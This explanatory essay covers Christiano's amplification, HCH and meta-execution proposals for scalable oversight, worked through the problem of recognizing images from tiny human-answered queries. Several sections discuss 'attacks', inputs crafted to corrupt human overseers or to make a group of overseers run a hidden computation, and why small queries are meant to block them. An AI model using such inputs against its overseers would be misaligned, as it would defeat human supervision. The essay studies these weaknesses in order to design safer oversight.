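# Breaking image recognition and other perception into short questions that people can answer

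## Why would anyone break seeing into short questions?

People can recognize a cat in a photograph at a glance. If asked how they knew, they may mention the ears or the whiskers, but they cannot give a procedure that a stranger could follow on a grid of pixels. Proposals for breaking perception into short questions replace that glance with the work of many people, each of whom sees only a small part of the image, or a short description of some region, and answers one question about it. One person might look at six pixels and say whether the left half is darker than the right. Another might read that two straight edges meet in a point above a rounded outline, and say what that could be part of. The answers feed further questions until someone can conclude that the photograph shows a cat.

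The idea comes from AI safety, where researchers wanted a way to supervise AI systems on tasks too large for any one person to judge. They discussed vision as a test case, and nobody proposed the scheme as a way to label photographs. Most of the thinking came from Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and the people who argued with him online. He described an idealised version of the scheme in January 2016 and gave a security argument for it that October. His *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (Christiano, 2017) compared the training method to that of a Go-playing program. In early 2018 he estimated how small a question should be. That May, *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out a related scheme in which two AI agents argue before a human judge. In October, *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei,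 2018) presented a formal version of the original scheme and its first experiments. The wider research area is now called "scalable oversight", which Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains as the problem of aligning models smarter than people.

### Amplification, HCH and distillation

The overseer is the person whose answers are the source of a system's behaviour. A query is one short question to one overseer, together with everything that person may look at.

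Amplification starts from the fact that a person with assistants can handle harder questions than the same person alone. Christiano and colleagues use the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. The overseer asks one assistant which design would be more useful and another which would cost more, has somebody look for risks, and then weighs the answers. Each assistant can split its own question again, down to matters such as typical waiting times. The split can be inefficient, as long as it produces a better answer than a single assistant would have given unaided.

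If every assistant is a copy of the overseer and can also consult further copies, the result is an idealised tree that Christiano calls HCH, a recursive name short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Each person in the tree thinks only briefly, but together they may do an enormous amount of thinking. If each person asks three sub-questions and the tree runs ten levels below the top, it holds 88,573 people. HCH is therefore impractical as a way to get answers, but it is useful for defining the answer a system ought to give.

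Distillation replaces the crowd with a model that learns to give directly the answer the whole tree of people would give. Training proceeds in rounds. An untrained model answers at random, so at first the overseer has no real help and can answer only the easiest queries. The model learns to copy those answers. The overseer can then give easy queries to several copies of the model and use their answers to handle slightly harder ones, which the model learns to answer in the next round. If the overseer calls two copies each time, a model that has been through n rounds imitates a tree of 2ⁿ − 1 people. After twenty rounds, that is about a million people, but answering a question at any stage takes only one person and two calls to the current model. Christiano compares this to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that used its network many times to search for a good move, then trained the network to predict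 what the search would find.

According to OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the method requires that a person can split a piece of the task into clear smaller pieces and can do the smallest pieces. For images, almost anyone can do the smallest pieces, such as saying which of two pixels is darker. It is much less clear whether anyone can split "is this a cat?" into parts that lead down to such comparisons.

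Christiano and colleagues say outright that their 2018 experiments do not show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. They tried five toy problems with exact answers, among them finding the shortest path through a network. In another, the model had to say where an item ends up after k repetitions of a fixed shuffle σ of 64 items. Because σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x)), a question about 40 repetitions becomes two questions about 20, and so on down to a single shuffle that the system can look up. Training on such decompositions worked almost as well as training on the correct answers. It took between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the program that supplied the decompositions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of labelled examples. But that program was written by hand to stand in for a human overseer, and nobody has a comparable formula for recognizing cats.

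In the experiments, the overseer sees only fragments of the input, while the model in training takes in all of it. The model learns from the answers the tree supplies, and the tree is no longer needed after training. Christiano and colleagues expect that the model may find shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole. This matters for images because a finished system could name the animal in a photograph in one step, much as people do, even though the people who helped train it saw only pieces of photographs.

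### Why the questions have to be small

The case for short queries is about security. Amplification itself doesn't require them, since an overseer could spend an hour on a document and consult assistants about the difficult parts.

A long input has room for content that exploits people's weaknesses, such as a persuasive but unsound argument, a threat, or a picture that misleads the eye in an unforeseen way. Christiano calls any input that makes the overseer stop behaving cooperatively an "attack". Adding people to a tree made of copies doesn't protect against attacks, because an argument that corrupts one copy will corrupt the others, and a corrupted copy can pass the argument along. A model that learns from the overseer also inherits these weaknesses, so any process that searches hard for whatever the overseer approves of is likely to find them.

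Christiano's remedy is to keep every overseer from seeing anything complicated enough to be an attack. His example is a person who fails whenever they read the phrase "not playing solitaire". If that person reads whole messages, an attacker only has to send the phrase. If a group splits up each message so that each member handles one word or one abstract statement about it, the attacker has to get the group itself to assemble the phrase and show it to somebody. That looks considerably harder, especially if the members choose their wording partly at random.

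Christiano also tried to define "complicated". If the overseer makes up queries at random, by any method that is not actively malicious, and μ(Q) is the probability of getting a given query Q, then the complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log μ(Q), so less likely queries are more complex. Suppose that half the time the overseer makes up a query by drawing a larger one and picking one of its N sub-queries at random. A sub-query that could have come from the larger queries Q₁, Q₂, … then has a probability of at least (μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + …)/2N. It is simpler than any parent whose share of that sum is below 1/2N. With N = 16 the threshold is 1/32, which means that a sub-query has to lose about five bits of information about where it came from. For example, "Do these two edges meet?" could come from a question about a cat, a roof or a folded napkin, and the person who answers cannot tell which. He was sure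 that this was not the right definition and expected someone to find a better one.

Christiano based his guess about how small the set of possible queries must be on what a team could check. Someone who writes a candidate attack every thirty seconds through a working year produces about 200,000 of them, and ten people produce two million. People who are trying to find attacks should succeed perhaps ten to a thousand times as often as chance would, so their two million attempts are worth 20 million to 2 billion random ones. On that basis, Christiano felt fairly safe relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack. He felt fairly unsafe at 10³⁰, which the ten people would need about 5 × 10²⁰ years to cover even at the most favourable rate, and he did not know where in between the attacks would begin. These are intuitions about a careful overseer who knows what to watch for, and they could be off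 by many orders of magnitude.

William Saunders, another researcher who was trying to work out what the scheme demanded, turned the two numbers into amounts of material that a person could look at:

| What the overseer sees | With 10⁸ possible inputs | With 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale pixels, 16 shades each | 6 | 24 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Arbitrary words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
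| Arbitrary lowercase letters | 5 | 20 |

Six pixels with 16 shades each can form 16⁶ patterns, or about 17 million, and seven can form more than 10⁸. It would take about 170 six-pixel patches, each two by three, to cover a thumbnail 32 pixels on a side. OpenAI also let the judge see six pixels in its first debate experiment, which used handwritten digits.

The pixel row is probably too strict, though. It counts every possible pattern of greys, including static that no camera would produce, whereas the row for typical English counts only likely text, which is why ten ordinary words fit where only two arbitrary ones do. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to resemble each other, just as neighbouring words constrain each other, so an overseer who had to deal only with common patches could look at somewhat larger ones within the same limit. Christiano's description of an overseer who can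 respond only to the billion most common queries allows this, but it doesn't allow patches large enough to show a whole cat.

A more serious difficulty is that a system can be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach was doomed, and gave $3,000 of it to Eric Langlois for raising this objection. Langlois pointed out that a group of people passing short messages can carry out any computation that a computer can. A carefully crafted input could therefore act as a program that the group runs without any member seeing anything alarming. Computer attackers use a similar method when they take control of a machine by stringing together harmless fragments of its own software. Saunders added that overseers who see very little may also be worse at noticing when this happens.

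The objection seems correct but limited. Small queries protect the overseer's judgment, but a picture designed to make the group answer "dog" might succeed without disturbing anyone's judgment. Distillation can add weaknesses too, since the trained model receives the whole input and may have blind spots that no person had. Christiano granted this from the start. He later wrote that meta-execution, his scheme for having people work on large objects through short messages, cannot provide the security on its own, though he still found the general approach plausible.

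### High bandwidth, low bandwidth and the lookup table

Saunders's main contribution was noticing that people were using one name for two different overseers. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day for each query and can read as much of the input as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer is only allowed to see inputs from a small finite set. This restriction covers both the original question and the answers to sub-queries, so the overseer has to pass most material along without looking at it.

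The high-bandwidth version is easier to believe in because a reader can imagine a large office of sensible people describing a photograph well. Saunders warned that the security argument applies only to the low-bandwidth version, so no one can combine that argument with their confidence that the high-bandwidth version would work. Christiano paid him $2,000 for explaining a design constraint that would make people less optimistic about the scheme.

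If an overseer can only ever receive 10⁸ different inputs, one could show them each input once, record the responses, and replace the overseer with a lookup table. At thirty seconds an entry, filling the table would take one person about 400 working years, which is a lot but not absurd for a large organisation. This works as long as the overseer carries no memory from one query to the next. If they sometimes answer the same input differently, the table can store probabilities. Anyone who doubts that many copies of a lookup table could recognise a cat should therefore have the same doubt about many copies of a low-bandwidth person. Whatever that person's visual system could do with a whole photograph matters only if it affects the entries in the table.

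### Universality, and why seeing is a hard test

Universality means that enough copies of a limited overseer could in principle do any task. Christiano asked whether this still holds for an overseer this restricted, or whether the group would get stuck at some level of ability however many copies were added. If universality holds, the table is a small core from which sophisticated reasoning of any kind can grow. He thought that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that it would use a core people explicitly understood rather than a messy one learned from human answers.

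Universality is easy to achieve in a narrow sense. A table with four entries describes a NAND gate, an elementary switch from which engineers can build any digital computer, including one that runs a trained vision model. A group answering short questions could therefore run the right program. But somebody has to decide how to connect the gates, and in this scheme that decision must also come from answers to short questions.

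Long division is easy to break into short questions because people learn it as a list of steps. Perception is harder because people cannot describe whatever steps they use to recognise a cat. An image is also far larger than any permitted query, and a two-by-three patch of fur looks much like a patch of carpet. One advantage of vision as a test is that success is easy to measure, since most people agree on which photographs show cats and trained models provide a standard for comparison. Christiano expected image classification to still work when broken into short questions. Critics replied that it might work only for categories whose differences people can explain.

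That exchange mixes several questions that can have different answers. Decomposition might be possible, in the sense that some tree of short queries ends in the right answer, and still fail to preserve human skill. For instance, the group might search through thousands of candidate rules until it found some that fitted a set of labelled photographs, and so learn to name cats without drawing on how its members see. Christiano accepted this sort of loss in translation, where a group will do worse than a translator if nobody in it reads the whole sentence. He thought the loss was tolerable if the group could relearn the skill from evidence or consult people who had it.

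Decomposition could be possible but take too many resources to be useful. Christiano's stated goal was to find, for each powerful AI technique, an aligned counterpart that works nearly as well, and a counterpart that needs a thousand times the resources will not displace the original. A tree that needed a billion answers for each photograph could therefore prove that decomposition is possible and still be useless, unless distillation spared people from supplying most of those answers. The toy experiments are evidence only about the resources needed, because they started from decompositions that somebody already knew how to write. They took about twice the computation of ordinary training for each question.

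## How can people work on an image that none of them sees whole?

A person who is allowed to see only six pixels can still direct work on a whole photograph if they can refer to it without looking at it. Meta-execution, Christiano's proposal for carrying out amplification, sets rules for doing this. Participants send each other short messages, which can contain labels that stand for things too large to show. Similarly, a librarian can use two shelf marks to ask a colleague whether one book is longer than another, without opening either.

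### Messages, pointers and four operations

Christiano calls the participants agents, because a trained model can take a person's place. A message consists of text and pointers, which are labels that lead to other messages or to agents. In the examples below, words in capitals are pointers. The question "Which is longer, RED or BLUE?" is equally short whether RED and BLUE stand for two words or two novels. Since a message behind a pointer can contain further pointers, large objects are represented as trees. A list, for instance, can be a message that holds the first element and a pointer to the rest.

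An agent can do four things. They can look, which means following a pointer and seeing the message behind it. If that message contains other pointers, they see those pointers but not what they stand for. They can spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to that agent. They can ask an agent a question and see the reply, and the question may include pointers that the sender has never followed. They can also reply to whoever asked them, which ends their part in the work.

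The process starts by asking one agent what an agent in state RED should do after receiving input BLUE. The state is whatever the system has stored from earlier inputs. In image recognition, the input is the picture, but the first agent has only the label BLUE at first. That agent's answer determines what the whole system does.

Nobody can alter an object once it exists. An agent who asks for a sorted version of the list PURPLE gets a pointer to a new list, and PURPLE stays the same. Similarly, an agent who wants more contrast in a dim corner of a picture can ask for a brightened copy, and everyone else with a pointer to the corner still gets the original. The same rule covers agents. After an agent answers a question, the questioner can put the next one either to a version that remembers the exchange or to the version from before it. Christiano assumed agents that a computer can copy. With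 people, the closest substitute for the earlier version is somebody new who has not seen the first question.

He uses this rule because changeable objects require an agreement about how everyone will use them. If one agent could brighten the corner in place, another agent measuring its darkness would need to know that this might happen. When nothing changes, an agent only has to work out what answer would be accurate and helpful.

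The first agent also gets a budget, for example 10⁹ operations. Looking at something or sending a message uses one operation. Anyone who asks a question must give the recipient part of their own budget, and the recipient can return whatever they don't use. An agent who has run out must reply immediately, but can use the reply to explain this and request more. Agents therefore have to decide which parts of an object to spend most of their budget on.

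### Reducing answers to yes or no

The first agent's reply is also a message and may be full of pointers. A computer can't act on "the animal described in GREEN", so Christiano has the system ask further questions until the answers are only yes or no. If the answer should be a word, the system asks for its first character and then for the rest of the word. For each character, it asks for the number that computers use as its code, then whether that number is zero, and whether it is even or odd. The code for a lowercase c is 99. If the system then repeats these questions for half the number, rounded down each time, it goes through 99, 49, 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1. Asking whether each is odd gives yes, yes, no, no, no, yes, yes, which identifies the letter. If an agent answers a yes-or-no question with anything else, the system asks again.

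Pixels can also be reduced to yes-or-no answers. Four answers pick out one of 16 shades of grey, so 16 answers describe a patch of four pixels. But this procedure only makes answers readable. Somebody still has to work out the answer to a question like "Is this a 7?", even though it is already a yes-or-no question.

### Recognizing a 7 in 341 queries

Christiano's description of meta-execution doesn't include an image, so the following example is an illustration, not an experiment. The picture is 32 by 32 pixels, with 16 shades from 0 (black) to 15 (white). It shows a white 7 on a black background. The 7 has a horizontal bar near the top and a stem that runs down and to the left from the bar's right end.

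PICTURE leads to a message with four pointers, one for each quarter of the image. Each quarter is again a message with four pointers, and this continues down to patches of 2 by 2 pixels, where an agent who looks finally sees shades of grey. If one agent handles each region, the numbers are as follows:

| Size of region | Queries | Operations for one such region, including everything inside it |
|---|---|---|
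| 32 by 32 | 1 | 681 |
| 16 by 16 | 4 | 169 |
| 8 by 8 | 16 | 41 |
| 4 by 4 | 64 | 9 |
| 2 by 2 | 256 | 1 |

That makes 341 queries. Looking at each region takes one operation, and so does each message in which an agent passes down a question. A budget of 10⁹ operations would allow about 1.5 million complete passes over the picture.

A patch of four pixels can have 16⁴ = 65,536 patterns, far fewer than the 10⁸ inputs that Christiano felt fairly safe about. A query includes a question as well as the pixels, so agents could ask roughly 1,500 different questions about such patches before the number of possible queries exceeded 10⁸. At thirty seconds an entry, one person could fill in the lookup table for one of those questions in about fourteen working weeks, and the same table would work for all 256 patches in any picture of this kind.

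The same limit applies to the replies that higher-level agents read. If an agent sees four replies together, and each can be any of n statements, there are n⁴ combinations, so n can't be more than 100 even with a single fixed question. An agent who needs richer replies can receive them as pointers and have other agents compare them, which takes more queries.

One path through the tree leads from the whole picture to the right-hand end of the bar, where the 7 has its corner. The queries run down the table and the replies come back up:

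| Region | Query | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | Is PICTURE a 7? | Yes. |
| Its upper right quarter, 16 by 16 | Where do bright strokes run in RED? | One enters from the left, bends sharply and leaves through the bottom. |
| The upper right quarter of RED, 8 by 8 | Where do bright strokes run in BLUE? | One enters from the left, turns and leaves through the bottom. |
| The lower left quarter of BLUE, 4 by 4 | Where do bright strokes run in GREEN? | One enters from the left and leaves through the bottom, on the right. |
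| The upper left quarter of GREEN, 2 by 2 | Which pixels in GOLD are bright? | The lower two. |

The agent who receives GOLD sees 1 and 0 above 14 and 15. The patch is on the upper edge of the bar, but the agent can't know that, or even that the picture shows a digit. The agent in charge of GREEN gets three more replies of the same kind. In the upper right patch the lower two pixels are bright, in the lower left patch the upper two, and in the lower right patch all four. Together, the four patches form a band two pixels thick that comes in from the left and turns down on the right.

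It takes twelve more leaf queries to establish that the other three quarters of BLUE are dark. The agent in charge of RED learns that the bar crosses the upper left of that region, turns in BLUE, and continues down through the lower right and lower left. The first agent, at the top, gets reports on all four quarters of the image. A horizontal stroke starts in the upper left and crosses to the upper right, where it bends sharply. It then runs down through the lower right quarter and ends in the lower left. This is a fair description of a 7, so the agent replies yes.

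This is easy because people already know how to describe a 7. Somebody had to choose the question about strokes before anyone had looked at the picture, but for a digit that question was obvious. With a photograph that might show a cat, the first agent would also have to choose a question without having seen anything, and could ask about ears, fur, outlines or many other things. Choosing what the replies should describe matters at least as much as the rules for passing them on.

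### What pointers add

An ordinary program could do most of this without pointers by cutting up the picture, handing out the patches, and carrying the replies up a fixed tree. But much of what matters in an image happens where two patches meet. Of the picture's 1,984 pairs of pixels that touch along a side, nearly half (960) are split between two patches, so no agent in the fixed tree sees both pixels together. The worst cases are the 64 pairs that straddle the picture's two middle lines, because information about their two pixels is combined only at the top of the tree, after four rounds of summarizing.

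The bar of the 7 crosses one of those lines. Suppose there were two bars instead, with the left one ending at the line and the right one starting there a few pixels lower. The agents on both sides would correctly reply that a stroke reaches the border, and the first agent would mistake the two bars for one.

With pointers, the first agent can check whether a stroke continues across the border between two quarters of the image. The agent can build a new object from parts of existing ones, such as a strip 2 pixels wide and 16 high that joins the last column of the upper left quarter to the first column of the upper right quarter. Agents can halve this strip repeatedly into eight 2 by 2 patches that straddle the border, which takes 15 queries in all. If a patch has bright pixels on both sides of the border at the same height, the stroke continues. Agents can follow a longer contour by repeating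 this check. Whenever an agent reports that the contour is at one side of a region, the next query is about the neighbouring region on that side.

Pointers also let people compare regions that are far apart. Take two windows in a photograph of a house, each 8 by 8 pixels. Together they have 128 pixels, so nobody may look at both. But an agent can ask whether LEFT and RIGHT match, and whoever receives the question can ask it again about each pair of corresponding quarters. The last pieces have to be smaller than in the 7, because each query now contains two of them. Two patches of 2 by 2 pixels have about 4.3 billion possible patterns, which is over the limit of 10⁸, while two strips of two pixels each have only 65,536. Comparing the windows down to strips takes 53 queries. If it only matters whether the windows are equally wide, asking for each width and comparing the two numbers is less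 work.

An agent can also ask again about part of the image when a reply is unclear. The reply about the upper left quarter might leave unclear whether the bar begins there or forms part of a closed loop, in which case the digit could be a 9. The pointer still leads to the same pixels, so the first agent can ask a more exact question, such as whether a second stroke leaves the left end of the bar and rejoins the stem. Examining that quarter again takes 170 operations, including the message, compared with 681 for the whole picture. Examining a single 4 by 4 region again takes ten if the agent already has a pointer to it. In a fixed tree, the first agent would have only the original replies and could not ask follow-up questions.

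The follow-up could go to the version of an agent that remembers the first question, but what it remembers counts toward the limit on inputs. An agent who looks at one patch and then a second has seen eight pixels, just as if both had been in one query. Under a strict limit, most follow-up questions therefore have to go to fresh agents, who can receive the earlier reply as a brief statement or as a pointer that they pass on without following.

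*Evolution of active categorical image classification via saccadic eye movement* (Olson, 2016) presents a program that recognizes digits by moving around an image, seeing only the nine pixels immediately around it at any time. This is good evidence that no part of the system has to take in a whole digit at once. It is weaker evidence for meta-execution, because Olson relied on simulated evolution, which can favour a useful way of moving around an image without anyone explaining why it is useful. In meta-execution, agents have to work out where to look by answering questions about it.

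### The missing worked example

Nobody discussing Christiano's scheme seems to have published an example of an image broken down in this way, either into patch queries or with pointers to sub-images. The closest example is Christiano's remark about two debaters arguing over a photograph, where a claim about a cat's ears leads to claims about lines and finally to one pixel. He suggested that amplification could classify the image by following the same tree of claims in reverse, but he didn't write the tree out.

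Christiano did sketch a decomposition for language. Wei Dai, who questioned him online about his proposals, asked to see one path from the root of a tree to a leaf, with the exact query and reply at each step. As a test, Wei Dai offered a sentence about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still for more than a few seconds at a time. In Christiano's sketch, an agent tries every way of cutting the list of words in two. For each cut, the agent asks what each part could mean and how plausible each meaning is, then asks what each pair of meanings could mean together.

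Two features of this sketch would carry over well to pictures. The agent uses more than one division, so a cut through an ear would do less harm, because another division would leave the ear whole. Also, nobody has to settle on one meaning for a part before the rest is known. A curved edge could remain a possible ear or leaf until other replies made one unlikely.

Christiano noted that working through the whole tree would be exponentially slow, but much of that work is repetition. Dai's sentence of 20 words has only 210 unbroken phrases, which recur under different cuts. Because messages never change, agents could store what they found out about a phrase and reuse it, at least where its possible meanings don't depend on the rest of the sentence. Storing results would also help with images, but trying every cut would still take a lot of work, because a picture of 32 by 32 pixels contains 278,784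 different rectangles, compared with the 341 regions in the example of the 7.

Dai had hoped for more detail than this, and he later wrote that explicit worked examples of meta-execution were badly needed. He found it hard to motivate himself to write one. If he got stuck, he expected to have trouble telling whether the task was impossible, he lacked the skill, or he had made a wrong choice several branches earlier. Anyone breaking down a photograph of a cat by hand would face the same uncertainty. Success would also be hard to interpret if the person writing the questions had already seen the whole picture, since they would know which questions to ask. A fair trial would have to start with someone who had only the pointer.

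## How could answers about edges add up to naming an object?

Someone who has only a pointer to a photograph must learn what it shows from other people's descriptions. The people at the bottom of the tree each describe a few pixels. Everyone above them combines statements about the parts of a region into a feature description, which is a short statement of what the whole region contains. For the scheme to work, these descriptions must combine into descriptions of larger and larger regions until one of them names an object.

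### From sentences to pictures

Christiano's sketch for the sentence about undisciplined children is a procedure of this kind. The agent tries each way of splitting the list of words in two, combines the plausible meanings of the two parts, and ranks the results.

An agent asked about a part handles it the same way, until the parts are single words. Meanings can be large because they can contain pointers to further descriptions. The phrase about the children might come back as "a noun phrase that refers to Y and whose use implies X", where X and Y are pointers. To rank the meanings, agents would ask what each would imply if it were right, which other words a speaker could have used for it, and how likely anyone is to want to say it. They could also search a large body of text to see how common a construction is.

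Christiano applied this only to language. The version for pictures below is an illustration that doesn't come from him. An agent with a pointer to a region cuts the region in two in various ways and asks for plausible readings of each piece. The agent then asks what each pair of readings could be when the pieces lie in that arrangement, and ranks the answers. As the regions grow, the descriptions change in kind:

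| Kind of description | Example | What the next agent up has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Edge | Bright above, dark below, rising to the right | Does the neighbouring patch continue it? |
| Contour | A line rises to a point and comes down again | Is it an outline, a crease or a shadow? |
| Part | A pointed, furry flap | What could it belong to? |
| Relation | Two such flaps of equal size on top of a rounded shape | Which objects have parts in this arrangement? |
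| Object | The head of a cat | Does the rest of the picture agree? |

The ranking questions also work well here. If the flap is a cat's ear, there should be a second ear nearby and eyes below, and an agent with a pointer to the picture can ask somebody to look for them.

Cutting works less well for pictures than for sentences. If agents store what they learn about each phrase, they have to consider 1,330 cuts for a sentence of 20 words. A picture of 32 by 32 pixels requires about 5.8 million, even if they only cut rectangles into smaller rectangles. If they keep three readings of each piece, each cut gives nine pairs to ask about, so the sentence takes about 12,000 questions and the picture about 52 million. Rectangles also fit objects poorly. The words of a phrase are usually next to each other, but a cat behind a fence appears in strips, and a rectangle that contains a whole ear also contains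 some of the wall behind it. Cutting along contours would be better, but agents would then have to find the contours before knowing what they belong to.

### How surroundings settle an unclear patch

Suppose two edges meet in a point in some small region. The agent responsible for it replies that this could be the tip of a leaf (50%), the gable of a roof (30%) or an ear (20%). Another agent replies that the rounded shape just below is a fruit (60%) or a head (40%). Further agents judge how well each pair fits together in this arrangement, on a scale from 0 to 1. An ear on a head gets 0.9, a leaf on a fruit gets 0.1, and the other four pairs get 0.01 each. All these numbers are invented. Multiplying the plausibility of both readings by the score for the pair gives the following:

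| Pair | Product | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Ear on a head | 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.072 | 66.5% |
| Leaf on a fruit | 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.030 | 27.7% |
| The other four pairs together | 0.006 | 5.7% |

An ear was the least likely reading of the pointed shape and is now the most likely, although nobody has looked at that shape's pixels again. Suppose another agent reports a matching point on the other side of the rounded shape. If that report is 16 times as likely when the shapes are an ear and a head as when they are any of the other pairs, the probability of an ear and a head rises to 97%.

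This works only if agents pass on readings they think unlikely. If the first agent had replied only "leaf", someone would have had to ask again to learn that the region might be an ear. The multiplication also treats the two replies as independent evidence, which they may not be. A shadow across both regions could mislead both agents in the same way.

Most people could supply the scores for the pairs, since they know that ears sit on heads. The 20% for the ear is much harder to explain, because somebody has to judge how ear-like a shape is from statements about its edges, without seeing it. People can describe the pixels at the bottom of the hierarchy and the named parts at the top, but not the steps in between.

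### How large a vocabulary can be

In the example of the 7, an agent who read four replies together could allow only 100 possible descriptions for each. In general, an agent who reads k replies together and may face N possible inputs can allow each reply at most the k-th root of N descriptions:

| Replies seen together | Descriptions allowed with 10⁸ inputs | With 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10,000 | 10¹⁵ |
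| 3 | 464 | 10¹⁰ |
| 4 | 100 | about 32 million |
| 8 | 10 | about 5,600 |

These figures assume that the agent always answers the same question. With 100 possible questions and four replies, the vocabulary shrinks from 100 descriptions to 31.

A hundred descriptions are barely enough for edges. Sixteen directions (about 11 degrees apart), two choices for which side is brighter and three positions within the region make 96 combinations. The remaining four descriptions are for an empty region, a texture, a corner and anything else.

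Suppose the outline of a cat's head is part of a circle with a radius of 60 pixels. Over six pixels it departs from a straight line by less than a tenth of a pixel, so no one at the bottom of the tree can tell that it bends. Over eight pixels it turns by less than 8 degrees, and agents looking at neighbouring regions will often report the same direction. An agent who combines the reports from four such regions in a row sees a turn of about 31 degrees and can report a curve. But the replies describe the curve in steps, and the agent may not be able to tell it from a chain of short straight edges.

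With a vocabulary of 32 million descriptions, a single reply could report any three of those edges at once, which would mostly remove the difficulty. But a vocabulary that large assumes the 10³⁰ inputs at which Christiano felt fairly unsafe, so much depends on where between the two numbers the attacks begin.

Agents can partly get around the limit. Besides putting details behind pointers, they can combine replies two at a time. Each reply can then be any of 10,000 descriptions, but combining them takes three queries instead of one. The vocabulary can also differ between levels, with one set of descriptions for edges and another for parts, as long as the question makes clear which set applies. There are too many object names for a single choice from 100, but two successive choices can pick out any of 10,000. With all these methods, each agent must still reduce what they learned to a short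 statement, and someone must have chosen a vocabulary that preserves the important differences.

### Parts that people wrote down

Researchers were trying to write such vocabularies long before anyone wanted to use them to supervise AI. In *Recognition-by-Components*, Biederman (1987) proposed that people recognize everyday objects from at most 36 simple volumes, called geons, such as blocks, cylinders, cones and wedges. Each geon is the solid swept out by moving a flat shape along a line. The shape's edges are straight or curved (two options), and it has one of three degrees of symmetry. Its size stays constant, grows, or grows and then shrinks as it moves (three options), and the line is straight or curved (two options). This gives 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 combinations.

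Biederman chose these distinctions because people can make them quickly from edges alone. They depend on whether edges are straight, curved, parallel or symmetrical, and on whether they end at the same point. These properties usually stay the same when the viewpoint changes, since a straight edge in a picture almost always comes from a straight edge in the world. People also have to choose between only two or three alternatives, which is faster and more reliable than judging whether a line is 10, 12 or 14 centimetres long.

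A vocabulary of 36 geons fits within the limit of 100. The relations between geons also matter. An arc attached to a cylinder makes a cup if it is on the side and a pail if it is across the top, though a classifier can achieve some accuracy by looking at patches without their relations. Biederman counted 57.6 possible relations between two geons, based on their relative size, which one is on top, and how they join. (The number isn't whole because he counted the vertical positions for only 80% of objects.) Two geons can therefore form 36 × 36 × 57.6, or about 74,600, different objects. An agent could be asked any of 1,300 questions about each of these objects without exceeding 10⁸ inputs. Three geons can form about 154 million objects, which is slightly over that limit, but almost none of those combinations exist. Biederman's generous estimate is that people know about 30,000 objects.

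In one experiment, 48 people tried to name line drawings of common objects, each shown for a tenth of a second. Some drawings lacked parts, so an aeroplane that needed nine parts to look complete might appear as a fuselage and two wings. When people saw only three or four parts of the more complex objects, they still named almost 90% correctly. In other experiments, people named simple line drawings almost as fast as detailed colour photographs. Removing pieces of the outline could make an object unrecognizable if the gaps fell where they kept people from recovering the geons.

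This is good evidence that a few parts in the right arrangement are often enough to identify an object, but much weaker evidence that a group could find those parts. Artists made the drawings, and at least three judges who could see each whole object agreed on how to divide it. The people who named the objects also saw everything at once. Biederman acknowledged that none of the experiments tested his particular set of geons. He also restricted the theory to things with definite shapes, and expected people to recognize sand or snow by texture and colour. A cat and a small dog would presumably consist of nearly the same geons, so a group would need a finer vocabulary to tell them apart.

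Image grammars were an attempt to turn lists of parts into something a computer could use. Zhu and Mumford's *A Stochastic Grammar of Images* (2007) represented objects with two kinds of rules. An "and" rule divides a thing into parts that must all be present and stand in certain relations. An "or" rule lists alternatives, such as the front, side and rear views of a car. Each alternative has a probability, and the program looks for the most probable set of choices that accounts for the whole image. Objects can share parts, so cars and trucks can use the same description of a wheel.

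In one of their case studies, the only basic element was a rectangle, and the rules described how rectangles form rows, grids, nested frames and boxes. Given a photograph of a kitchen, the program first found four clear rectangles. It used these to infer possible larger structures, predicted where those structures would contain more rectangles, and checked the image there. It could find some rectangles only in this way, because something covered them or the image was too poor. As with the ear and the head, a larger structure supplied what the local evidence lacked. The method is also close to Christiano's procedure, except that the people who wrote the rules knew in advance that kitchens are full of rectangles.

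Grammars did best where such knowledge was easy to write down. *Bottom-Up/Top-Down Image Parsing with Attribute Grammar* (Han and Zhu, 2009) applied one to buildings, hallways, kitchens and living rooms. Researchers had been working on image grammars since the 1960s, but the work stalled in the 1970s for about 25 years. According to Zhu and Mumford, the most obvious reason was that nobody could reliably compute the symbols from raw pixels. It is easy to write a rule that a row of cupboards consists of rectangles, but far harder to write a rule for telling whether certain grey pixels are the edge of a cupboard or a reflection on its door.

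Learned features overtook hand-designed ones because training could supply those lower levels. From 2012, neural networks trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, classified images much better than systems built on hand-designed features. Zhu and Mumford had reasonably objected that learning methods needed too many examples and dealt badly with new arrangements of parts, whereas grammars could manage with 20 to 50 distinct examples per category. Examples later became easy to get.

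Grammar researchers moved toward learning as well. Tu, Pavlovskaia and Zhu, in *Unsupervised Structure Learning of Stochastic And-Or Grammars*, wrote a program that learns the rules from data, starting from a trivial grammar. Fisher and Rao (2022), in *Recursive Neural Programs*, trained a neural network to find both the parts and their arrangement. The network can build a handwritten 4 from three copies of one straight line, each moved and turned into place. They demonstrated it on digits, handwritten characters and small pictures of clothing, which are much simpler than photographs of cats.

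### Parts that networks learned

Ordinary vision networks also contain parts, although nobody designed them to. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examined InceptionV1, a network Google researchers trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its neurons are arranged in layers. Each neuron uses the numbers from the previous layer to compute a number for every position in the image, and a high number means the neuron has responded to something there. The weights of the connections determine what it responds to.

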